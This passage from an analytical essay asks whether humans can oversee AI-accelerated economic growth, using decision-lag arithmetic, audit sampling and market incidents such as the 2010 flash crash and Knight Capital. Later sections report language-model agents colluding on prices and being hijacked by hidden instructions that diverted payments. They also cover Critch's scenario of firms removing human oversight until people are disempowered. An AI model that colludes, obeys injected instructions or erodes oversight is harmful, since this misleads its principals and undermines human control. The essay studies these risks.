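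SVB's failure doesn't prove that people can't oversee something that doubles every 15 months. The Fed had loosened its rules for banks of that size in 2019, and any banking textbook covers the risk that sank SVB. A supervisor with the same information and a stricter mandate could have acted a year earlier. But growth made ordinary delays more dangerous, because by the time supervisors finished each assessment, the bank was larger than the one they had assessed.

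### How much changes during a delay

The same effect in a whole economy is easy to calculate. If output doubles every *T* years and a decision takes *L* years, then during the delay output grows by a factor of

2^(*L*/*T*)

With a one-year lag and a doubling time of 15 years, output grows by 4.7 percent before the decision takes effect. If the doubling time is one year, output doubles, and if it is one month, output grows by a factor of 4,096. The table applies the formula to the lags above. The column for a seven-year doubling time roughly matches China's pace when its economy grew by 10 percent a year.

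| Decision and its lag | Doubling in 15 years | 7 years | 1 year | 3 months | 1 month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekend bank rescue, 4 days | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 3% | 10% |
| Emergency law, 13 days | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 10% | 34% |
| Interest rates, 6.5 weeks | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9% | 41% | ×2.8 |
| First GDP estimate, 75 days | 1% | 2% | 15% | 77% | ×5.5 |
| Fast regulation, 1 year | 4.7% | 10% | ×2 | ×16 | ×4,096 |
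| Contested regulation, 2.5 years | 12% | 28% | ×5.7 | ×1,024 | × about 1 billion |

The economy couldn't reach the last figure in the table, because it would run out of energy long before then. An economy that doubled every month would grow 10,000-fold in just over 13 months, and at today's efficiency it would then need more energy than the Earth receives from the sun. An agency that started writing a rule when the boom began would publish it more than a year after the boom ended.

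It is a matter of judgement how much an economy can change before a decision about it is out of date. Suppose the limit is a doubling, which is generous. Regulations that take two and a half years to make would then be out of date by the time they were finished if the economy grew about 32 percent a year, roughly where explosive growth begins. Rules that take a year would be out of date if output doubled annually. GDP estimates would stay useful until the doubling time fell to two and a half months, and scheduled interest-rate decisions until it fell to six and a half weeks. Both doubling times are at or beyond the fast end of what known resources allow. Emergency measures would still arrive in time at any plausible speed of growth.

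A stricter test is whether people could keep up as well as they do now. If the economy doubled every year, an agency that now takes two and a half years to write a rule would have to do it in two months, the FOMC would have to meet every three days, and a GDP estimate could be no more than five days old. Statisticians and central bankers might get some of the way by choice, since statisticians could publish sooner by accepting less accuracy and central bankers can meet whenever they like. Agencies have less room to speed up because the law often requires them to consult the people a rule affects, which takes time.

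Emergency powers can't simply replace ordinary procedures either. The Fed made six emergency cuts in 36 years, or one every six years. If shocks came ten times as often, it would make one about every seven months, which a central bank could handle. In an economy that doubled every month instead of every 15 years, shocks that kept pace with growth would come every 12 days. The same few officials would have to start on the next emergency before they had finished with the last, and nobody would have time to prepare the legal powers that made the SVB rescue so quick.

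### Bigger decisions or more of them

The weak step in this argument is treating growth in output as a measure of how much people have to decide. Total output is the number of decisions multiplied by the output each one governs, so it can double when either doubles. A utility that orders a hundred identical power stations instead of one needs a bigger budget and more land, but it still has only one design to approve. The FOMC sets a single interest rate, and would still set one if the economy were ten times larger.

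China is the best real example of people keeping up with fast growth. Its economy grew by about 10 percent a year for long periods under a human government. Thirty years at that rate multiplies output by 17, and it didn't require anyone to think 17 times as fast. MacAskill tells 80,000 Hours that 10 percent seems to him a good rate, fast enough to improve people's lives quickly and familiar enough to manage. He thinks rates far above that would leave too little time to think things through.

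China's example doesn't carry over easily to much faster growth. Doubling every seven years means a yearly growth rate only a third of the rate at which explosive growth starts. China also grew largely by adopting methods that richer countries had already tried, so people elsewhere had made many of the difficult decisions, and many of the mistakes, decades earlier. A machine economy at the frontier of technology would have nobody to copy. China does show that a government can survive 28 percent growth during a contested regulation, the figure in the table's second column.

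Making each decision larger has a drawback, which Gerlach explains using interest rates. Between meetings, the rate that would suit the economy drifts away from the rate the Fed has set. With fewer meetings, the gap grows wider before the committee can act, so it more often has to change rates by half a percentage point instead of a quarter. Gerlach expects going from eight decisions a year to six to have a small effect. But the same reasoning applies to any institution that handles growth by deciding more at once. It makes fewer corrections, and each mistake affects more of the economy before the next correction.

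### What a random sample can rule out

Where growth does bring more decisions, people needn't check them all. MacAskill's managers, who spot-check the work of AI, would be doing what auditors already do. Suppose a firm's software places orders and gets 5 percent of them wrong. If auditors check 2,000 orders chosen at random, their estimate of the error rate will usually be within about one percentage point of the true rate. That margin depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on how many orders the firm has placed. If the firm grew from a hundred thousand orders to a hundred billion, the same small team could still estimate the error rate about as accurately.

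Rare disasters are different. Suppose a small share *p* of decisions would be catastrophic, and auditors check *n* decisions and find nothing wrong. If the failures are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the largest *p* that the auditors can't rule out with 95 percent confidence, which is about 3/*n*.

After 10,000 clean checks, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. That would allow 300 disasters a year in a firm that makes a million such decisions a year, and 300,000 in one that makes a billion. To keep the possible number of disasters constant, the auditors have to double their checks whenever the number of decisions doubles. If only one decision is fatal, they must check 95 percent of all decisions to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

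Auditors can improve on a random sample by checking the largest transactions most closely, and a firm can limit the damage by capping what any single order may spend. Both methods work only for dangers that someone has thought of. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, and in the worst cases they aren't. SVB's supervisors rated its management satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2021, and in most of those years any sample of its customers would have shown people leaving their money where it was. The danger was that they would all move it on the same day. Many copies of one AI system could all fail in the same way when they meet a situation that didn't occur in any of the decisions the auditors checked.

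Fast growth also makes audit samples go out of date. If the total number of decisions doubles every month and an audit takes three months, seven-eighths of the decisions made by the time the auditors report will have come after they drew their sample. This does no harm if the software and the market have stayed the same, but it matters a great deal if the firm has since replaced the software.

### How much of the growth would be new

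Much therefore depends on how many of an economy's decisions are of a new kind. A rough estimate can be made from research figures that Erdil and Besiroglu cite, which imply that each doubling of the machine stock raises productivity by about a quarter, with the rest of the growth coming from more machines of the same sort. US output per head has long grown by 2 percent a year, and at that rate a rise of a quarter takes about 11 years. If the machine stock doubled every year, people would have to deal with about 11 years' worth of new technology each year. That is close to MacAskill and Moorhouse's century in a decade, which they derive separately from the growth of AI research.

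At that pace, technology would make 28 years' worth of progress while an agency spent two and a half years on a contested rule, as if officials had started on a rule for the internet in 1998 and published it in 2026. If the machine stock doubled every three years instead, technology would make about nine years' worth of progress in the same period. That is roughly what happens now when a US agency takes a decade over a workplace safety rule. Such delays often have bad results, but a country can function despite them.

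Economic growth could therefore speed up a great deal without people having to make decisions faster, but only up to a point. People could oversee almost any amount of repeated activity by setting rules and checking samples, as long as the errors are common or small. Their ordinary way of making rules for new things would probably stop working at a growth rate between a doubling every three years and a doubling every year. This estimate is crude because productivity is a poor measure of novelty. A slightly better solar panel and a new kind of weapon may raise productivity by the same amount, even though only the weapon requires a treaty.

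Technology can also change quickly while output hardly speeds up. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to advance mathematics, software and simulation first, since these don't have to wait for factories or slow experiments. People watching GDP would then get little warning. But an invention leaves people some time if nobody has put it to use yet. In MacAskill's example, AI might design thousands of promising drugs, and each would still need human trials and a regulator's approval. The backlog would last for as long as companies needed the regulator's permission.

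## Have markets already become too fast for people?

A trading firm doesn't need permission for each order, whereas a drug company has to wait for a regulator before it can sell a new drug. High-frequency traders, whose software places and cancels orders within thousandths or millionths of a second, now do much of the trading in US shares, futures and government bonds. Several times since 2010, prices in these markets have collapsed, or a firm has lost a huge sum, before anyone understood what was happening. Investigators have studied these episodes in enough detail to show which abilities people had lost by then and which they still had.

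### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 or 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as fast, in what people now call a flash crash. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures trading, investigated it together. Their staffs reconstructed the afternoon in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

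The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each contract was worth about $55,000. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. standing orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program with a target of selling 9 percent of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. When the company had made a sale of this size before, it combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

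High-frequency traders probably bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold on to what they buy, and after building up about 3,300 contracts, they sold 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. Over the same minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts. The fund's program reacted only to trading volume, so the extra trading made it sell faster. The price fell by 3 percent in four minutes.

The feedback was worst just after 2:45. In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with, because they were mostly passing the same ones back and forth. Under the program's 9 percent formula, this trading alone added about 2,400 contracts to the program's selling target for the next minute, 12 times as many as the traders had absorbed. The price dropped a further 1.7 percent in about 15 seconds, and standing orders to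 buy fell to $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, so it sold more than half of its contracts while the price was recovering.

A second crisis hit individual shares after the futures had started to recover. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares have software that stops trading when prices move too far, so that staff can find out what is happening. Much of this software stopped trading at around 2:45. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether a catastrophe had happened that they hadn't heard about. Some firms left the market altogether. Others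 went back to trading by hand, but could follow only some of their usual shares because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

With so few buyers left, orders to sell at any price were matched with "stub quotes", the absurd prices that firms post when they don't want to trade but a rule requires them to quote a price. Some shares changed hands for a penny and others for $100,000. By about 3:00 staff had checked their data and returned to the market, and most prices were back to normal. After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's own regulator agreed to cancel every trade priced at least 60 percent above or below the security's 2:40 price. The agreement covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, but more than 98 percent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 had changed hands within 10 percent of their 2:40 price.

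### What five seconds could do

A person can press a button in about a quarter of a second, but five seconds is hardly enough to understand a market that has just lost 5 percent, so most of the buy orders that arrived during the pause probably came from software. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that the safeguard stopped trading when a chain of waiting orders would have moved the price by more than 6 index points, a little over half a percent. During the pause, traders could place, change or withdraw orders but could not trade. The market then reopened with an auction, as it did at the start of each day. This gave buyers time to gather before the next seller reached them, but people had made the important decision well in advance, when they wrote the rule.

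According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the regulators' advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well in this case but worried that it might be too short if major news broke.

The recovery also makes it harder to blame the crash on one reckless order. If the fund's selling had been enough to cause the crash, prices should have kept falling after the pause, when the program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell. The seller, Waddell & Reed, made a similar argument. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* quotes its statement that the E-mini rose during its sale, but that is true only of the second half of the sale. Gregg Berman, an SEC adviser who worked on the investigation, gave a more convincing account in his speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010). He said that the order changed how other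 traders behaved, and that this change took several minutes to spread through the market.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined those other traders using records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. Of the more than 15,000 accounts that traded, they looked at those that bought and sold all day without holding much, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. These 16 accounted for 34 percent of trading on the earlier days and 29 percent on the day of the crash. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

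The paper then compared, second by second, how the traders' holdings changed as the price moved. The holdings of the 16 fast accounts moved with the price in the same way during the crash as on the three days before. These accounts bought as the price began to rise, sold as it began to fall, and got rid of their contracts quickly. The slower intermediaries changed their behaviour. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of everyone else. Berman reported something similar for shares, where 17 such firms did 40 to 50 percent of the trading by value and took up about as many standing orders as they supplied.

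So a supervisor watching any one of these programs for odd behaviour would probably have found nothing wrong, because the trouble came from how the programs affected one another. The safety pauses at individual firms had the same weakness. Each firm was sensible to stop trading when it no longer trusted its data, but when many stopped at different moments, they removed buyers the others relied on. Shares in Procter & Gamble, one of the largest US companies, were down 23 percent at one point. According to Berman, nobody in the market put up the $25 million that would have stopped the fall there, and the shares lost another 13 percentage points before recovering within minutes.

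### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US shares, had the simpler problem of switching off its own software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened.

Knight was preparing for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. In the last days of July, a technician copied new code to seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function broke a customer's order into smaller ones and was meant to stop once the order was filled. But in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that made it stop and never retested it. The new code used the same switch as the old function, so orders for the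 new scheme turned on Power Peg on the eighth server.

The server kept sending orders, and in 45 minutes Knight's system turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for every minute the software ran.

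Staff had plenty of time to react. From 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened, Knight's system sent them 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior staff could see a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The unwanted positions eventually came to more than 3,000 times that limit, which Knight hadn't linked to any control that could stop an order. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits, so staff had to know them already.

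Staff searched for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then malfunctioned in the same way as the eighth. Forty-five minutes was enough time to disconnect the system, but the SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance for its technology staff on when to do so.

Knight's managers were on the loop only in name, because they couldn't trace what they saw to its cause quickly enough to stop it. They had also had a warning in October 2011, when Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks quoted prices based on test data. Knight fixed that fault but didn't ask more broadly whether other systems could send mistaken orders. NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC* records that Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges. By then it had merged with another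 trading firm.

Knight's loss is therefore better evidence of bad management than of a limit on how fast people can think. A second technician, or an automatic cut-off linked to the account's limit, could have prevented nearly all of it. But speed did make ordinary carelessness more damaging, since a clerk who misread 212 paper orders could not have made 4 million trades in a morning.

### Twelve minutes in the Treasury market

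The market for US government bonds, called Treasuries, is one of the most important in the world and was worth $12.7 trillion at the time, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Just Released* (2015). A bond's yield is the yearly return to a buyer, and it falls when the price rises. On 15 October 2014, between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., the yield on the ten-year bond fell by 0.16 percentage points and then rose back. Over the whole day it moved within a range of 0.37 points. Only three days since 1998 had seen a wider range, and all three had major policy news. The only notable news on 15 October was a slightly disappointing report on retail sales, released more than an hour before the swing.

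Nine months later, staff from the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve Board, the New York Fed, the SEC and the CFTC published *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015). They had records of individual transactions in the main parts of the market but could not find a single cause. Investors' overall holdings hardly changed during the 12 minutes, so a rush to change positions couldn't explain the swing. No single large order seemed directly responsible either.

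The staff did find conditions that probably contributed to the swing. The number of standing orders had fallen sharply in the hour before. Fast trading firms, which did more than half of all trading, kept quoting prices close to the market but for smaller amounts. Banks widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and for a while offered almost no bonds for sale. Just before the swing, a wave of cancelled orders slowed the futures exchange's computers. During the swing, firms ended up trading with themselves more often than usual. The staff could not say whether the cancellations or the self-trading helped cause the swing.

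Investigators could trace the sequence from one order to a market-wide fall in 2010, but they found no such sequence for 2014 despite having good data. This suggests that the 2014 event was too complicated for people as well as too fast. More time would have helped a trader who wanted to step in, but the investigators had more time and still found no answer. The harm was small, since trading never stopped and the price corrected itself. According to the report, trading Treasuries was by most measures as cheap and efficient as it had ever been. The report raises the possibility that better trading on ordinary days brings rare, severe swings with it.

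### Spikes and races

These events lasted minutes. Neil Johnson, a physicist then at the University of Miami, and colleagues looked for much shorter ones in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013). They searched US share prices from 2006 to early 2011 for moments when a price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8 percent in total, within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 such crashes and spikes, or about 15 per trading day across the market.

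Johnson and colleagues found that events shorter than about a second were much more common than they would have expected from the longer ones, and that their sizes followed a different pattern. They suggested that people can't take part in events this short, so the market becomes a group of machines that react only to one another.

That explanation goes further than their data, which recorded prices but not who was trading. In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) studied similar events in four especially volatile months and attributed them instead to US trading rules, particularly a type of order that lets a trader use up all the standing orders on one exchange without first checking for better prices below the top of the queue on other exchanges. One large order of this kind can move a price ten steps in an instant, and a person may have decided to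 send it. Prices clearly often move and recover too quickly for anyone to respond, but it is much less clear that machines reacting to one another are usually the reason.

In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) used message records from the London Stock Exchange, which include failed attempts to trade as well as completed trades. When news changes what a share is worth, any standing order at the old price becomes a bargain. Fast traders race to accept it while the firm that placed it races to cancel. The researchers found about one race per minute in the shares of each of the 100 largest companies. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, so at least 25,000 of that length could take place one after another in the time a person needs to press a button.

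Races between trading firms made up about a fifth of all trading, and six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of the wins and losses. The cost to other investors was roughly 0.005 percent of the value traded, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. The study puts the total at stake in the world's stock markets at about $5 billion a year. That is a lot of money for a contest that does nothing for long-term investors, and a redesigned auction might avoid some of it. People have no chance of winning these races, but this hardly matters to most of them because the charge per trade is so small.

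### A $23 million book about flies

Pricing software can also go wrong at a much slower pace. In April 2011, Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a blog post called *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. The book was *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on fly genetics by Peter Lawrence, and two booksellers on Amazon were each offering a new copy. Eisen tracked their prices and worked out that one seller set its price once a day at 0.9983 times the other's. The other then set its own at about 1.2706 times the first seller's.

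One day's changes multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.2706 ≈ 1.268

so they rose by 27 percent a day and doubled about every three days. At that rate, a $100 book passes $23 million in a little over seven weeks. Eisen guessed that the dearer seller didn't have a copy and planned to buy one from its rival if an order came in. The cheaper seller simply wanted to be slightly cheaper. Each rule made sense as long as the other seller's price didn't depend on it. The day after the peak, one of the sellers cut its price to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed.

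Either seller could have corrected the price on any day for weeks. The problem was the number of decisions rather than their speed, because a shop with thousands of listings can't check them all. The loop was harmless because nobody had to buy the book. A faster-growing economy would probably contain many more such loops, and some of them would involve goods that people can't do without.

Software that raises prices by a few percent, to its owner's benefit, is harder to notice than an obvious mistake like the book's price. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple learning programs compete in a simulated market. The programs couldn't communicate and weren't told to cooperate, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price and kept prices high by answering any price cut with a temporary price war. This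 took hundreds of thousands of rounds in a market that hardly changed, so the experiment doesn't show that pricing programs learn to do this in real shops.

Pricing software may have raised profit margins at German petrol stations, where it became widely available in 2017. In a 2020 working paper, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues identified likely users from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28 percent if both did. The rise began about a year after adoption, which fits the idea that the programs had to learn. The 28 percent figure is uncertain because the study had to infer which stations used the software.

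High prices may not require learning. Brown and MacKay, in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), showed that a shop that can change prices quickly may discourage slower rivals from cutting theirs. The slow shop knows that its rival will match any cut within hours, so a cut would win few customers. Speed then hurts buyers even though nothing crashes and no program breaks down. People can investigate and change the rules, as they did after the crash of 2010, but first somebody has to suspect a problem, and it is easy to miss that petrol costs slightly more than it should.

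### Markets of AI agents

The programs in all these cases followed fixed formulas or learned one narrow task, but people could use AI agents built on language models to buy almost anything. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices in a simulated market. The models soon charged more than the competitive price, though they had not been told to collude. Small changes to harmless-sounding instructions affected how much more they charged.

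Researchers at Microsoft built a larger test called Magentic Marketplace, which Bansal, Hua and colleagues described in a 2025 paper of the same name. In experiments with 100 simulated customers and 300 businesses, the customers' agents searched for a restaurant or a building contractor, messaged the businesses' agents, compared their proposals and paid. The researchers knew what every customer wanted and what every business could supply, so they could calculate how good each purchase was.

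The best models came close to the ideal result when the search tool gave them the right businesses to choose from. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and offering them more options often led to poorer choices. Most models also tended to accept the first proposal they received, which gave a quick reply 10 to 30 times the advantage of better quality. A business in such a market would gain more by investing in a faster agent than in better food. Share traders in London raced because the first to act got the bargain, but these customers' agents created a needless race, since getting an offer a second earlier didn't make the dinner any better.

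The experiment also tested manipulation by businesses. Some made false claims about awards or reviews, and others hid instructions to the customer's agent in their messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted nearly all of these attempts. With several other models, hidden instructions could divert every payment to the dishonest business. If many customers used the same vulnerable model, one successful trick would work on all of them at once.

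These results describe simulated customers and models from 2025, which much more capable models have since replaced. The agents' preference for the first offer may already have disappeared, or better instructions could remove it. But the agents' behaviour will probably still decide what sellers compete on. If agents reward speed, sellers will become faster even when no customer wants them to.

Financial authorities have begun to worry about similar effects in the markets they oversee. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators and central banks from the largest economies, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that firms relying on the same few models and data sources might all trade in the same direction. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that trading models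 might learn that market stress is profitable and act in ways that make it more likely. Both warnings are about what could happen, but authorities might not yet know if it had started. In October 2025, a further Financial Stability Board report found that they were still at an early stage in monitoring how financial firms use AI.

### Slower powers that people kept

In 2010 people couldn't intervene during the 14 seconds when the same contracts were repeatedly changing hands, but by that evening they had cancelled the worst trades. Schapiro and Gensler (2010), in *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*, note that a preliminary report appeared after 12 days. The SEC then announced automatic pauses for individual shares, months before it had a full explanation. People could therefore still change the rules before they fully understood what had happened.

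Understanding the crash took much longer. Berman said a dedicated team needed three months to collect comparable order data from the stock exchanges because every exchange kept its records differently. Experts told the investigators that nobody could reconstruct the day to the millisecond, so the investigators mostly analyzed it minute by minute. The full report came out 148 days after a crash that lasted about 20 minutes. Delays like this mattered little because the economy was growing slowly. The table uses the formula from the previous section to show how much output would grow between each event and its official explanation at different doubling times.

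| Event | Length | Time to official report | Growth if output doubles in 15 years | 1 year | 3 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crash of May 2010 | 20 minutes | 148 days | 1.9% | 32% | ×3 |
| Treasury swing, 2014 | 12 minutes | 271 days | 3.5% | 67% | ×8 |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 45 minutes | 441 days | 5.7% | ×2.3 | ×28 |

If output doubled every year, the report on the 2010 crash might still have described a recognisable market. If it doubled every three months, the market would probably have changed too much for the findings to be useful, unless the growth came mainly from more of the same trading. Better record-keeping could shorten these delays a good deal. Berman argued for a single record of all orders, and said that with one he could have given his speech a few months earlier.

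None of these episodes depended on fast economic growth. While the US economy grew by a few percent a year, trading firms became thousands of times faster than people because being first was profitable and computers were cheap. Fast growth also doesn't have to bring fast trading, since a factory that doubles its output every year could still make most of its purchases over days or weeks.

The power to cancel trades is the safeguard least likely to carry over to the rest of the economy. In 2010 exchanges could undo 20,000 trades because each was only an entry in a record. Buyers of US shares then had three days to pay and sellers had three days to deliver, so people had time to reverse a mistake before any money moved. Nobody can cancel a shipment of food that customers have eaten or a power station that is half built. Even the stock market now has less time to reverse mistakes. US regulators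 cut the interval to two days in 2017 and to one in 2024, because a shorter wait makes it less likely that a buyer or seller will go bankrupt before the trade is complete.

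## Why would firms and governments take people out of economic decisions?

When US regulators shortened the time that buyers and sellers of shares have to complete a trade, they accepted having less time to undo mistakes because waiting also had drawbacks. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley, imagined a whole economy making the same tradeoff repeatedly. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) presents his story of a "production web" in several versions, which differ in who automates what and when.

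### The production web

The story begins with technology companies selling management software that analyses a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them and even handle conflicts between colleagues. Firms that keep making decisions the old way fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry, and some firms automate even the chief executive's job.

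The most automated firms respond faster and can handle more deals at once. Soon, firms in materials, property, construction and utilities trade heavily with one another and with new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. One firm develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most firms in this network of firms have replaced all their employees, who leave with generous retirement packages, and the network can run without outside supplies.

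Banks run by people are now too slow for these firms, so the firms switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without the usual payment records. Regulators struggle to find out how the firms produce so much so cheaply. They also have trouble bringing a case, because competition cases depend mainly on showing that consumers are worse off, and consumers are buying excellent goods at very low prices. Even the firms' directors can't tell whether the firms are still serving people.

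In another version, the banks keep up by automating, and regulators demand regular reports on how the firms spend their money and how society benefits. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the firms, and those countries' output and exports boom. Stricter countries do the same or lose importance. Critch also wrote a version in which firms automate engineering before management. In every version, the firms eventually use up resources that people need to survive. That ending requires a further argument about what automated firms would pursue.

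Critch argues that competition pushes the economy in the same direction no matter which firm or system takes each step. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and he catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one member. Likewise, closing one firm or repairing one AI system would leave the competition in place, and another firm would take the step instead.

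The versions all end the same way, but this is weak evidence for the claim because Critch wrote them all on the same assumption. One reader, who admired the post and assigned it to everyone he mentored, objected that in it much of the economy always adopts the most efficient method. Large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can object to what a firm is doing.

Other readers asked why an automated chief executive that did what its board wanted wouldn't discuss the situation with the directors. Critch replied that at first it would. In his scenario, the directors' comments at regular check-ins keep the program's decisions close to what they want. But the directors come to see the check-ins as slow and bureaucratic, and they increasingly tell the program to act without consulting them, even if the program warns that its decisions will suit them less well.

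Every board in this account wants all boards to keep their check-ins. But each board does better by dropping its own, because it gets ahead of rivals that keep theirs and avoids falling behind rivals that don't. The boards fail to reach an agreement, partly because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on.

Governments might solve this problem for firms. One reader pointed out that a few large powers control a large share of the world's output and can compel firms, whereas a company's board can't compel its rivals. This seems right within one country, since a firm loses nothing to domestic competitors by obeying a rule that binds them too. But countries face the same dilemma with each other. Critch estimated at least a 10 percent chance that, this century, two or more societies would each keep loosening their control over technology until people died out, though he didn't show how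 he arrived at that figure.

### What a month of waiting costs

How hard it is for a board to keep its check-ins depends on what they cost. Imagine two investment funds that start with $1 million each. The fast fund lets software invest without asking anyone and doubles its money every month. The cautious fund waits for people to approve its investments and doubles every two months. After a year, the fast fund has doubled 12 times and the cautious fund six times:

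2^12 = 4,096 and 2^6 = 64

The cautious fund has $64 million and the fast fund has $4.1 billion, 64 times as much. Nobody who put money into the cautious fund is poor, but its share of the two funds' combined money has fallen from half to 1.5 percent. Investors who are free to choose will probably move to the fast fund, which widens the gap.

For the numbers to come out this way, people must take as long to approve a month's investments as the software takes to double the money. Suppose more generally that the software needs a time *T* for each doubling and that people add a wait *W*. By the time the fast fund has doubled *n* times, the cautious fund's size as a fraction of the fast fund's is

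2^(−*n* × *W*/(*T* + *W*))

The table gives this fraction after one year.

| Wait for approval at each doubling | Fast fund doubles every year | Every 3 months | Every month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | almost 100% | almost 100% | 99% |
| 1 day | almost 100% | 97% | 77% |
| 1 week | 99% | 82% | 21% |
| 1 month | 95% | 50% | 1.6% |

If money doubles once a year, about the fastest pace Binder calculated for an economy that builds its own machine workers, a month's wait leaves the cautious fund only 5 percent behind its rival after a year. The fund would take 13 years to fall to half its rival's size. If money doubles every three months, the same wait leaves it at half its rival's size within a year. Directors' check-ins that do little harm at the start of a boom might therefore be ruinous later, even if the meetings take no longer.

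The way a firm organises its approvals matters as much as how long each one takes. Thirty one-day approvals would delay the fund by a month if they had to happen one after another, but by only a day if thirty people gave them at the same time. People can also approve next month's plan while the software is still carrying out this month's, or set a spending limit in advance and review only the exceptions. A board under pressure to speed up can try all of these before it needs to give up control.

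Waiting for human approval also matters little when another step takes much longer. If a power station takes three years to build, its owner gains almost nothing by skipping a week of review. The pressure to stop waiting for people should therefore be strongest in trading, software and negotiation, where one round of work takes minutes or days. Known resources don't allow a whole economy to double every month, but a single fund can grow much faster than the economy for a while by taking business from others.

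The example so far assumes that human approval has no benefits. Suppose instead that approval prevents mistakes that would wipe out a fund, and that an unsupervised fund has a 10 percent chance of making one each month. Out of 100 unsupervised funds, about 28 would survive the year. Those 28 would still have about 18 times as much money in total as 100 funds that required approval. Competition could therefore fill a market with unsupervised funds even if most such funds failed.

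In the original example, approval pays for itself on average only if it prevents a risk of ruin above 29 percent a month. If money instead doubles once a year and approval takes a month, preventing a risk of about 5 percent a year is enough. At that pace, firms have good selfish reasons to keep checking anything that could bankrupt them.

### More AI to keep up with AI

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues list four pressures on firms to hand decisions to AI. One is competition. They expect AI to make better and faster decisions about investment and supplies, so a firm with strict human oversight might be unable to compete.

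The other three would apply even if nobody were in a hurry. Training a human expert takes years, whereas a firm can add another copy of a program for the price of the computing, so investors favour firms that can expand by copying. Employers also pay social security contributions and must follow rules on wages and safety, which have few equivalents for software. Kulveit and colleagues' term for this, "regulatory vacuum", is too strong, since the SEC held Knight Capital responsible for what its software did. But the costs of employing people still make a human approver more expensive than a program that does the same job.

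The remaining pressure comes from expectations. If people expect machines to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to learn it, and firms have less reason to train them. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more necessary. This could begin before any machine can do the work, so a forecast that people will leave a job could help cause them to leave, even if it was too optimistic about AI.

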